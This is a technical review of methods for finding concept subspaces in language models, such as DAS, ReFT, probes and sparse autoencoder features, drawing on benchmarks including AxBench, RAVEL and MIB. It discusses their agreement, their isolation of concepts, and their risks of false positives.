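Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, compared DAS with four other methods in GPT-2 Small's first layer. They used short film reviews built from a template, with a positive or negative adjective, and fitted each direction to the residual stream at the adjective. Besides a linear probe and the difference of means, they tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variance, and k-means, which sorts the states into two groups without labels and subtracts one centre from the other. The cosines were:

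| | DAS | Probe | Difference of means | PCA | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 1 | 0.871 | 0.869 | 0.799 | 0.726 |
| Probe | 0.871 | 1 | 0.991 | 0.902 | 0.794 |
| Difference of means | 0.869 | 0.991 | 1 | 0.946 | 0.831 |
| PCA | 0.799 | 0.902 | 0.946 | 1 | 0.880 |
| K-means | 0.726 | 0.794 | 0.831 | 0.880 | 1 |

A random direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.024 with any of the five directions. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five are noisy approximations of a single direction.

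The cosine similarities are far too high for coincidence, but noise may not fully explain the remaining differences. The probe and the difference of means are almost identical, and both PCA and k-means are closer to those two than to DAS. The cosine of 0.87 between DAS and the difference of means is an angle of about 30°, so a unit vector along DAS has a component of length 0.49 perpendicular to the difference of means.

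Even a tiny angle can matter on other text. The researchers took the web-text tokens with the most extreme values along each direction, again in the first layer, and asked GPT-4 whether the tokens were positive or negative. The probe's direction was right for 89% of them and the difference of means for 80%, despite their cosine of 0.991. (DAS scored 86%. The researchers checked GPT-4's labels only briefly.)

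The directions also differed in how much they affected the output of a larger model, Pythia-1.4b. On the template reviews, DAS scored 109.8%, as discussed earlier, while the other four methods scored between 62.7% and 73.9%. On real reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, DAS scored 47.0% and the others between 17.8% and 30.8%. With a three-dimensional subspace, DAS's Treebank score fell to 35.9% while its template score hardly changed, presumably because the extra dimensions had fitted something specific to the template.

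Agreement between the methods is weak evidence against errors they share. All five directions came from the same adjectives in the same sentences. PCA and k-means use no labels, but the researchers had already supplied the contrast by writing reviews that differed mainly in sentiment. If the negative adjectives had also been rarer words, all five directions could have partly captured word frequency and still agreed. The Treebank results are stronger evidence against such a shared error, since the directions still had some effect on sentences not written from the template.

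### How far apart should the directions be?

DAS and the difference of means should give different directions even when neither is noisy. Tanyel and Ayvaz predict that, just before the output, a direction trained for a larger effect lies near the bisector of the mean difference and the readout direction (the one along which the log odds rise fastest). They found median cosines of 0.89 to 0.98 between trained DAS directions and the predicted direction, depending on the model.

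If θ is the angle between the mean difference and the readout direction, the cosine between their bisector and the mean difference is cos(θ/2), which is 0.77 at the median angle of 79.7°. The table gives this cosine for several angles, next to the effect the earlier formula predicts for the bisector.

| Angle θ | Cosine of the bisector with the mean difference | Effect relative to whole-state patching |
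|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 45° | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 1.5 |
| 79.7° | 0.77 | 3.3 |
| 90° | 0.71 | whole-state patching has no effect |

As long as whole-state patching moves the output the right way, the cosine with the mean difference cannot fall below 0.71. The last row is the dormant pathway. A direction can have a cosine of 0.77 with the mean difference, which looks like strong agreement in a space with thousands of dimensions, and still get about 70% of its effect from the excess over whole-state patching. Only a cosine close to 1 is evidence against such an excess.

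For the sentiment directions, the similarity of 0.87 between DAS and the difference of means would correspond to an angle of about 60° in the table. Tigges and colleagues trained DAS to maximise the logit difference, which is the kind of objective the theory describes. But the theory is less accurate in early layers, and with so few adjectives some of the gap may be noise. Measuring the gradient at that layer would help to separate the objective's effect from noise, because only a tilt caused by the objective should point toward the gradient.

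### Reading a concept and writing it

A probe and a difference of means can also give different directions without either being wrong. Suppose the first coordinate of a state holds c + n, where c is the concept (1 or −1) and n is unrelated noise, and the second coordinate holds n alone. The average states for the two values of c differ only in the first coordinate, so the difference of means points along (1, 0). A probe separates the two values better by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the noise, so it points along (1, −1)/√2. The cosine between these directions is 0.71.

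If the later layers also recover c by subtracting the coordinates, DAS trained for a larger effect should find the bisector, about (0.92, −0.38), which has a cosine of 0.92 with both the difference of means and the probe direction. The difference of means describes how the concept moves the state, and the probe describes how to read the concept from it, but DAS has to use one direction for both. Which direction counts as the concept's therefore depends on whether the question is about moving the state or reading the concept.

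A strong penalty on the size of a probe's weights stops the probe from cancelling noise in this way. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that such a probe returns the difference of means when the concept moves the state along a single line. That could be why the probe and the difference of means were almost identical for sentiment.

Disagreement may also mean that the probe found information the network doesn't use. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) compares a sentiment direction in a Qwen model with a subspace built from emotion directions. It measures their overlap and trains probes on the emotion scores, but states that these tests show what sentiment information can be recovered, not whether the unmodified model uses it.

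The learned direction can also be the one that is wrong. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a model compares numbers. At one site, a learned direction partly encoded the outcome of the comparison instead of the number it was supposed to represent, so the researchers replaced it with the direction in which the states varied most. Training with a loss on the output can lead to this mistake, because changing the outcome of the comparison changes the answer just as well as changing the number.

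### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well different methods detect a concept in text and steer a model to write about it. It used 500 concepts and two layers each of the instruction-tuned models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The methods that learned from labelled data got 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

AxBench introduces ReFT-r1, a rank-one form of ReFT that learns a single direction w. The score of a token with state h is h·w, or zero if that is negative. To steer, the method adds a multiple of w to every token's state, so unlike LoReFT, it reads and writes along the same direction. During training, this multiple is the average of the text's k highest scores. Training makes the model more likely to produce text that expresses the concept, and a penalty pushes the text's other scores toward zero.

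Wu and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
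| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Asking the model in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The first three methods detect concepts about equally well, with no statistically significant differences between them. But ReFT-r1 steers more than twice as well as the difference of means, which steers more than twice as well as the probe. Methods that detect a concept equally well can therefore differ widely in how well they steer. Similarly, using the labelled examples to choose a better dictionary feature raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

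ReFT-r1's loss trains it for both detection and steering, so its good scores on both don't establish that it found the model's own concept. They show that Gemma's states contain directions that can do both reasonably well, but not that Gemma uses those directions on ordinary text. Training on the output is also not enough for good steering. A vector trained only to make the concept-bearing text more likely scored 0.912 on detection but had the worst steering score of all, 0.026.

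The high detection scores may also reflect a common confound. A baseline that counts words and uses no hidden states scores 0.914, which Wu and colleagues attribute to statistical biases in text written by language models. In the training data, GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept and Gemma wrote the ones without it, so a direction could partly separate two writing styles. Style is less useful on the test set, which includes texts by GPT-4o-mini that use a related word in an unrelated sense.

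One experiment in the appendix is more favourable to learned directions. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 on thousands of concepts in both Gemma models, fitted an affine map (a matrix and a constant) from one model's directions to the other's, and tested it on concepts not used in the fitting. Directions mapped from the 9B model to the 2B model scored 0.954 on detection, against 0.965 for directions trained in the 2B model. Those mapped from 2B to 9B scored 0.974, against 0.966 for directions trained in the 9B model. Steering scores fell more, from 0.509 to 0.444 in the 2B model and from 0.630 to 0.541 in the 9B model.

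If training had picked an arbitrary convenient direction for each concept, a map fitted to other concepts could hardly have predicted it, so the directions must follow some systematic structure. Some of that structure may come from the synthetic text rather than the models themselves. Both models saw the same kind of text, and concepts with similar vocabulary could get similar directions for that reason alone.

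The poor results for dictionary features are less settled. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the labels were the problem. They matched each feature's activity with the tags users had given to posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and chose a steering strength for each feature. On the AxBench measure, the features then steered almost as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting.

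AxBench fixed its concepts in advance, while Jørgensen and Hansen removed features that a separate score predicted would steer badly, then kept the 50 best matches between features and tags. Their result shows that a dictionary contains some features that steer well, and that finding them takes labelled data. Filtering for steering ability also makes their selection more like DAS, because it takes the effect on the output into account.

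### Where whole subspaces overlap

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, compared DAS subspaces with probes in Llama-3.1-8B. They used plain addition and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?" For each task, they trained DAS separately to find the answer at the last token. At layer 18, subspaces of 8 to 16 dimensions had an IIA between 85.2% and 98.3%.

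The answer subspaces for the different tasks overlapped much more than random ones, as measured by the average cosine of their principal angles. The researchers also trained linear probes on addition problems to predict the sine and cosine of the sum for a given period. For example, the sums 4, 14 and 24 have the same sine and cosine when the period is 10. The researchers then measured the fraction of each probe direction's length that lay inside a DAS subspace. For a random direction and a subspace with 16 of 4,096 dimensions, this fraction would be about 0.06.

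The probes overlapped substantially with the DAS subspaces, even for tasks the probes had not been trained on. The period-100 probe overlapped only with the addition subspace, which Feucht and colleagues attribute to addition being the only task whose answers can exceed 100. The two methods found related structure even though the probes were trained without patching and the subspaces were trained on patched outputs.

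Random subspaces are probably too lenient a baseline here. To stabilise training, the researchers started DAS within the principal components that account for at least 90% of the variance in the states. Probes fitted to similar states may favour the same components, and two methods confined to them would overlap more than random directions drawn from all 4,096 dimensions. A better baseline would draw random subspaces from those components.

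The comparison confirmed the DAS result but also corrected its interpretation. The researchers had used DAS to look for a subspace that held the answer, such as "February". But when they patched the combined answer subspaces of the two tasks from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to output 14 (or sometimes 114), never a month. The subspace held the sum 6 + 8, which later layers turn into February. The high IIA for months, taken alone, would have suggested that the subspace represented the month.

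A probe for circular structure would have missed the mechanism entirely. Language models can arrange months on a circle, so Feucht and colleagues also searched for that circle at the last token. They could not reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, although DAS could already change the answer at layer 18. The probe's failure at earlier layers showed only that the information was not yet arranged in a circle.

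### Comparing with dictionary features

No study seems to have projected a DAS or ReFT subspace onto sparse autoencoder features and reported the overlap. AxBench compares the scores of the two kinds of direction, and Feucht and colleagues compare DAS with probes, not with dictionary features.

Comparing a learned subspace with dictionary features would need its own baseline. A dictionary for Gemma-2-2B can have about 16,000 features in a state of 2,304 dimensions. A random direction typically has a cosine of 0.02 with any one feature, but its best match among 16,000 random features would reach about 0.09 by chance. Agreement with a combination of features is meaningless unless the researcher limits how many features can be combined, because that many features can usually add up to any direction.

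A low cosine between a DAS direction and a dictionary feature is also weak evidence that the two methods disagree. The features of a sparse autoencoder usually have activations of zero or more, so a dictionary may have one feature for singular subjects and another for plural ones. A DAS patch that changes singular to plural has to lower the first and raise the second. If the two features are perpendicular and equally strong, the DAS direction is their difference and has a cosine of only 0.71 with the plural feature, even though the two features together fully describe the change. Each feature also has one direction that the autoencoder uses to detect it and another that it uses to rebuild the state. These can differ, so the cosine can depend on which one is compared.

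Dictionary features are also a doubtful standard. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) reviews several reasons. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained identically except for the random seed learn different features. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes and found no canonical set of units. In larger dictionaries, one feature can split into several, and a specific feature can absorb part of a more general one. A DAS direction may therefore fail to match a feature only because of the dictionary's seed or size.

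Features matched between two dictionaries can still point in quite different directions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that with limited training data, matching features by their encoder directions can produce largely the same pairs as matching by their decoder directions, while far fewer of the pairs are closely aligned.

Agreement may be better at a coarser level. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found weak alignment between the feature directions of different autoencoders, but strong alignment between the features' responses to inputs from one family of related values, such as colours of different hues. A study of DAS could make a similar comparison by computing, for each of several independently trained dictionaries, the subspace spanned by the features that respond to subject number, and checking whether the DAS direction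 falls inside it.

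## What is the best evidence that a learned subspace isolates a real concept?

The direction for name order in GPT-2 Small's residual stream passed several checks, but the most convincing one relied on a circuit that other researchers had already traced by hand. Selectivity can be tested without a known circuit. If a subspace holds a city's language, editing it should change the language the model names but not its other answers about the city.

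### Changing one attribute and leaving the others

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a benchmark, *RAVEL*. It covers five types of entity (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations), each with four to six attributes. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. To test a candidate subspace for "continent", they run a model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the subspace's value with the one from a sentence about another city, such as "Tokyo is a large city". They make this patch in the residual stream at the last token of the city's name. If the subspace holds the continent, the model should now answer "Asia". The same patch in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

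The benchmark has three scores. *Cause* is the share of patches that give the target attribute the source entity's value. *Iso*, for isolation, is the share that leave a different attribute at its original value, averaged over the other attributes. *Disentangle* is the mean of the two.

Whole-state patching cannot do well on both halves. In "Paris is in the continent of", the attribute comes after the city's name, and in a language model of this kind each token's state depends only on that token and earlier ones. The state at "Paris" is therefore the same whichever attribute follows, and a given patch changes it in the same way. Copying in Tokyo's entire state should change the predicted continent, which helps Cause, but it should change the predicted language too. A patch can pass both halves only if it changes something that later layers use for one attribute and not for the other.

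The test may sometimes be too strict. A city's country determines its continent, yet the test's ideal edit changes the country from France to Japan and leaves the continent as Europe. If a model computes the continent from the country, correctly editing the country would also change the continent, which would lower the score.

### Why a larger effect can mean worse isolation

A direction that scores well on effect size can still fail a test of isolation. For example, suppose the state stores country in its first coordinate and language in its second, and later layers read the first for country questions and the second for language questions. Switching from Paris to Tokyo changes both coordinates by 1.

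| What the patch copies | Change in the country answer | Change in the language answer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | 1 | 1 |
| The country direction (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| The direction with the largest effect on country, (0.924, 0.383) | 1.207 | 0.5 |

The last direction is halfway between the one the model reads to answer country questions and the one along which the state changes. It tilts towards language because language varies with country, which gives the patch a larger difference to copy. Ranking by effect size would put it above the true country direction, but testing it with a question about language reveals the problem.

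Ordinary DAS, which trains only on changing the target attribute, behaves much like this. On cities not seen in training, its "country" subspace in Llama2-7B scored 83.8 on Cause and 30.1 on Iso, so the patch usually changed the country and usually changed other attributes too. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced multi-task DAS (MDAS), which adds to the loss the average cross-entropy for keeping each of the other attributes unchanged. With MDAS, the Cause score for country fell to 65.6 and Iso rose to 82.7.

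A high Iso score is weaker evidence when isolation is part of the loss, because the method was trained to produce it, as with a high IIA. Isolation also doesn't exclude a dormant pathway. If the later layers use some direction only for country questions, and that direction hardly varies on ordinary inputs, a subspace that mixes it with a disconnected direction could pass both halves of the test. Isolation does rule out an intervention that pushes the output indiscriminately or swaps the entity's whole identity.

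### How the methods scored

Huang and colleagues compared eight methods for choosing what to copy, using entities and sentence templates held out from training. The probing method, relaxed linear adversarial probing, searches for the subspace whose removal makes it hardest for a linear classifier to predict the attribute. The neuron mask swaps individual coordinates of the state without rotating it. The table gives Disentangle scores for Llama2-7B, averaged over the five entity types.

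| Method | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neuron mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Neuron mask, multi-task loss | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The comparison lacks a baseline for interpreting these scores. Llama2-7B answered about 95% of the selected prompts correctly, so an edit that did nothing would score about 95 on Iso and close to 0 on Cause, for a Disentangle score of roughly 48. The sparse autoencoder and the probe score no better than that. DAS scores about 9 points higher than this baseline, and MDAS scores 12 to 18 points higher.

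The averages also hide large differences between entity types. For cities, MDAS reached 73.4 on new entities, with an Iso of 89.8 and a Cause of 57.1. For verbs, whose attributes include the past tense and the pronunciation, it had an Iso of 90.2 and a Cause of 8.8. It had learned an intervention that does almost nothing, perhaps because a verb's past tense is hardly separable from which verb it is. So the strong evidence of isolation comes from only some kinds of attribute.

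The size of the subspaces weakens the result a little. Huang and colleagues report that MDAS gets high scores with 4% of the state's dimensions, but they note in their appendix that 512 or 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions worked better for most attributes. Larger subspaces generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Iso score.

The most persuasive part of RAVEL is where the methods failed.

 

MDAS could separate a city's language from its continent. It could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, although its loss trained it to do so. These two pairs were hard for all five supervised methods in the experiment, despite their different objectives. If training could install any behaviour the labels specified, these pairs should have been no harder than the rest, so the failures suggest that the network limits what the edit can do. The Iso score of MDAS for "country"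 also rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, which is consistent with the network separating the attributes gradually. However, part of the difficulty may come from the data, because a city's language is largely predictable from its country and few pairs of cities differ in one but not the other.

### A shared benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a common test for such methods. One of its two tracks tests how well methods find a named variable in a model's hidden states, scored mostly by IIA. This track includes part of RAVEL and adds tasks where the correct answer after the patch differs from the answers in both the base and source runs.

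In one of these tasks, the model answers multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object. The hypothesised algorithm finds the position of the right choice, then looks up its letter. Suppose the right choice is fourth in the base question and second in the source question, and the two questions use different letters. Patching the position from the source into the base should make the model answer with the letter of the base question's second choice. A method that copies the source's answer fails this test. Addition allows a similar test. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, patching the carry from the source should change the answer from 42 to 32, because no digit is carried in 30 + 47.

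In Mueller and colleagues' comparison, DAS had the best results overall, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. They do not find its lead surprising, since DAS is the only method they compared that learns its features under supervision from the algorithm. They treat it as an upper reference point for unsupervised methods. DAS also trains on the output used to score it, as it does on CausalGym.

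The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a competition built on this benchmark, produced the first entries to beat DAS on it. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that only one team entered this track, with two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a tanh function, which squashes large values. The other adds a small multilayer perceptron during training. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B as of November 2025, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

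| Variable | Whole state | Sparse autoencoder | DAS | DAS with tanh | DAS with perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 53 (62) | 64 (72) | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country of a city | 47 (53) | 50 (57) | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language of a city | 47 (57) | 55 (57) | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Position of the right choice | 46 (68) | 58 (65) | 77 (91) | no entry | 81 (94) |
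| Letter of the right choice | 77 (100) | 80 (99) | 94 (100) | no entry | 95 (100) |
| Carried 1 in addition | 35 (45) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | no entry |

Half of the city questions ask about the attribute that the patch targets, and half ask about another attribute. The benchmark drops questions that the model gets wrong without a patch. An edit that did nothing would therefore score at least 50 in the first three rows. Whole-state patching scores about 50, and DAS scores only modestly higher for "country". The two extensions roughly double or triple that margin at best, and they do not help on addition.

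Arad and colleagues are cautious about the winning methods because a very expressive map may find almost any feature, including ones the model does not have. They cite the non-linear alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues as an example, and ask for more controls to show that the map has not itself learned the variable. The most helpful control would be to train the map the same way on an untrained network, the test that exposed this problem in the non-linear maps.

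The benchmark's best evidence that a learned subspace matches one of the model's own concepts probably comes from the position of the right choice. On pairs where copying the answer is not enough, DAS reached 91% at its best layer, while patching the whole state reached 68%. DAS did much worse on the carried 1 in addition. It scored 35% at its best layer in Gemma-2-2B, which Mueller and colleagues consider chance level, and they see only faint signs of success in Llama. They suggest that these models may not have such a variable, or may store it non-linearly.

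### HyperDAS and the price of a stronger learner

DAS needs someone to choose the token position. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to make that choice. The network takes a description, such as "the country of a city", and the hidden states of the base and source runs. It then pairs a base token with a source token and builds a subspace for the concept by reflecting a learned set of directions. For the base "Vienna is in" and the source "I love Paris", it should pick the last token of "Vienna" and the token "Paris", and patching the subspace should make the model answer "France".

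On RAVEL with Llama3-8B, HyperDAS reached an average Disentangle score of 84.7, compared with 76.0 for MDAS. A single HyperDAS network trained on all five entity types reached 80.7. These were the best published RAVEL scores for the model at the time, but most of the gain disappeared in an ablation in the same paper. If a concept has a location, an intervention should read and write it in the same place, so Sun and colleagues also trained a symmetric version of HyperDAS with this constraint. It scored 76.9, less than a point above MDAS, and was much better than MDAS on cities but much worse on verbs.

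Without the symmetry constraint, the network read from one token and wrote to another. For three-token city names, it took the value from the last token of the source name at least 95% of the time and wrote it to the second-last token of the base name. This may be harmless, for example if later layers collect information from both tokens. But an edit that writes a value where the model does not normally store it is closer to LoReFT than to DAS, and it could use a dormant pathway.

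Sun and colleagues warn that giving supervised interpretability models too much power risks false positives, because such a model can steer the network instead of uncovering its structure. They saw two ways this can happen in their own training.

HyperDAS receives the base prompt as input, so it could learn to swap everything when the question asks about the target attribute and nothing when it doesn't. It would then pass RAVEL's cause and isolation tests without finding any subspace. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the question from the hypernetwork.

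The other shortcut is blending tokens. HyperDAS may blend several source tokens during training, though a penalty pushes it to pair tokens one to one. Versions trained with no penalty or too strong a penalty still reached a Disentangle score of about 94 when blending was allowed, but failed when the evaluation forced each base token to match a single source token. The version with too strong a penalty had been writing mixtures of many hidden states, which Sun and colleagues describe as closer to steering or editing. A high Disentangle score can therefore come from a procedure that doesn't isolate the concept.

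### New entities, sentences and models

Huang and colleagues trained linear probes at layer 7 and tested them on RAVEL's two kinds of held-out data. The probes predicted almost every attribute perfectly in new sentences about familiar entities, but on new entities their accuracy fell to 78% for a city's country, 18% for its latitude and 1% for a laureate's year of birth. The test on new entities is therefore more informative, as the test on new names was in Pythia.

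DAS has an advantage in generalising to new values, because it copies a value from a real run and need not have seen that value in training. On verbs absent from training, its past-tense subspace had a Cause score of 92.0 but an Iso score of 11.9, so it was moving the whole verb. Only a subspace that both generalises and isolates the attribute supports the claim that the network has a variable for it. Even then, the size of the effect may be inflated, because the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured usually persisted on held-out prompts.

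Testing whether a subspace transfers to another task can correct the name researchers gave it, as happened when Feucht and colleagues patched a value from a question about months into an addition problem.

A subspace might also transfer between models. Model stitching can test this by training a map from one network's states to another's and checking whether the second network still works. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, explains why success proves little. The map needs to produce only a few states that suffice for the right behaviour, it may read directions that the first network ignores, and other researchers have stitched together networks trained on notably different tasks.

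Grant's alternative learns one rotation for each network, then swaps the same rotated coordinates between networks in both directions and within each network. The coordinates must work in every swap, which is harder to achieve by accident than a one-way map. Most of the experiments use small networks trained to count, for example by seeing a run of symbols and producing the same number of responses. They show that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on the task, so the method can detect differences as well as matches. But each rotation is still trained on outputs, and a match could in principle consist of two mixed directions that work together. For language models, the nearest evidence is from AxBench, where a map between the concept directions of two Gemma models transferred detection well and steering less well.

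### Combining two ReFT edits

ReFT's project page, *What is representation finetuning?* (2024), describes a demonstration that seems to suggest the learned subspaces are meaningful. The developers trained one group of subspaces to complete sentences in German after an English prompt and another to follow instructions in English. When they applied both groups at once, the model followed an English instruction and answered in German, which neither group had been trained to do.

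The page attributes this to the fact that LoReFT learns orthogonal subspaces. The algebra supports part of that explanation. If the rows of R₁ and R₂ are all perpendicular to one another, the two edits write to separate coordinates, and adding both to the state h gives

h + R₁ᵀ(W₁h + b₁ − R₁h) + R₂ᵀ(W₂h + b₂ − R₂h).

Multiplying this by R₁ gives exactly W₁h + b₁, as if the second edit were not there, and the same holds for R₂. So neither edit overwrites the other at that site. The later layers still receive both changes together, and the formula doesn't guarantee that they will combine them sensibly. In this model they did, so its later layers can apparently handle a push towards German and a push towards following instructions at the same time.

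A single example without scores is weak evidence that the model has a "German" subspace. Perpendicular rows prevent the edits from interfering regardless of what the rows represent, so two arbitrary perpendicular subspaces might combine just as well. A better test would copy the German subspace's value from a run on real German text, as DAS does, and check whether the model changes language without changing the content of its answer.

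### Networks whose variables are known

In all these tests, researchers infer a variable that they cannot inspect directly. They can avoid this by building a network that implements a known algorithm, or training one to follow it, and checking whether DAS recovers the algorithm's variables.

Sutter and colleagues ran such an experiment with And-Or-And and And-Or, and the rotations fitted the built-in algorithm much better than the rival. DAS benefited from the variables being linear, but not from their being in individual neurons, because its search starts from a random rotation and would do as well if the variables lay along any other perpendicular directions. IIA does not measure how close the learned subspace is to the planted neurons, but the principal angles between them would.

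The three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues is less favourable evidence. Its signal passes through unit 3 by construction, but the direction with the largest effect is about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71). That direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with unit 3 and a component of 0.55 along the dormant unit. Training with a loss that rewards a larger effect would lead to it. Because the network is tiny and was designed to be a difficult case, it shows that DAS can miss a known variable but not how often it does.

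These tests are not conclusive, because one plants variables that are easy to find and the other is designed to mislead the method. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes a larger model with a known mechanism. Following an approach called InterpBench, Mueller and colleagues trained this network to carry out indirect object identification through a circuit they had specified. They use it to score methods that rank the connections between components, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.44 for random ranking. Their results for DAS come from other models. Training DAS at every site of this network, including the MLP layers that the specified circuit bypasses, would show whether it finds the planted variable and how often it reports one where there is none.
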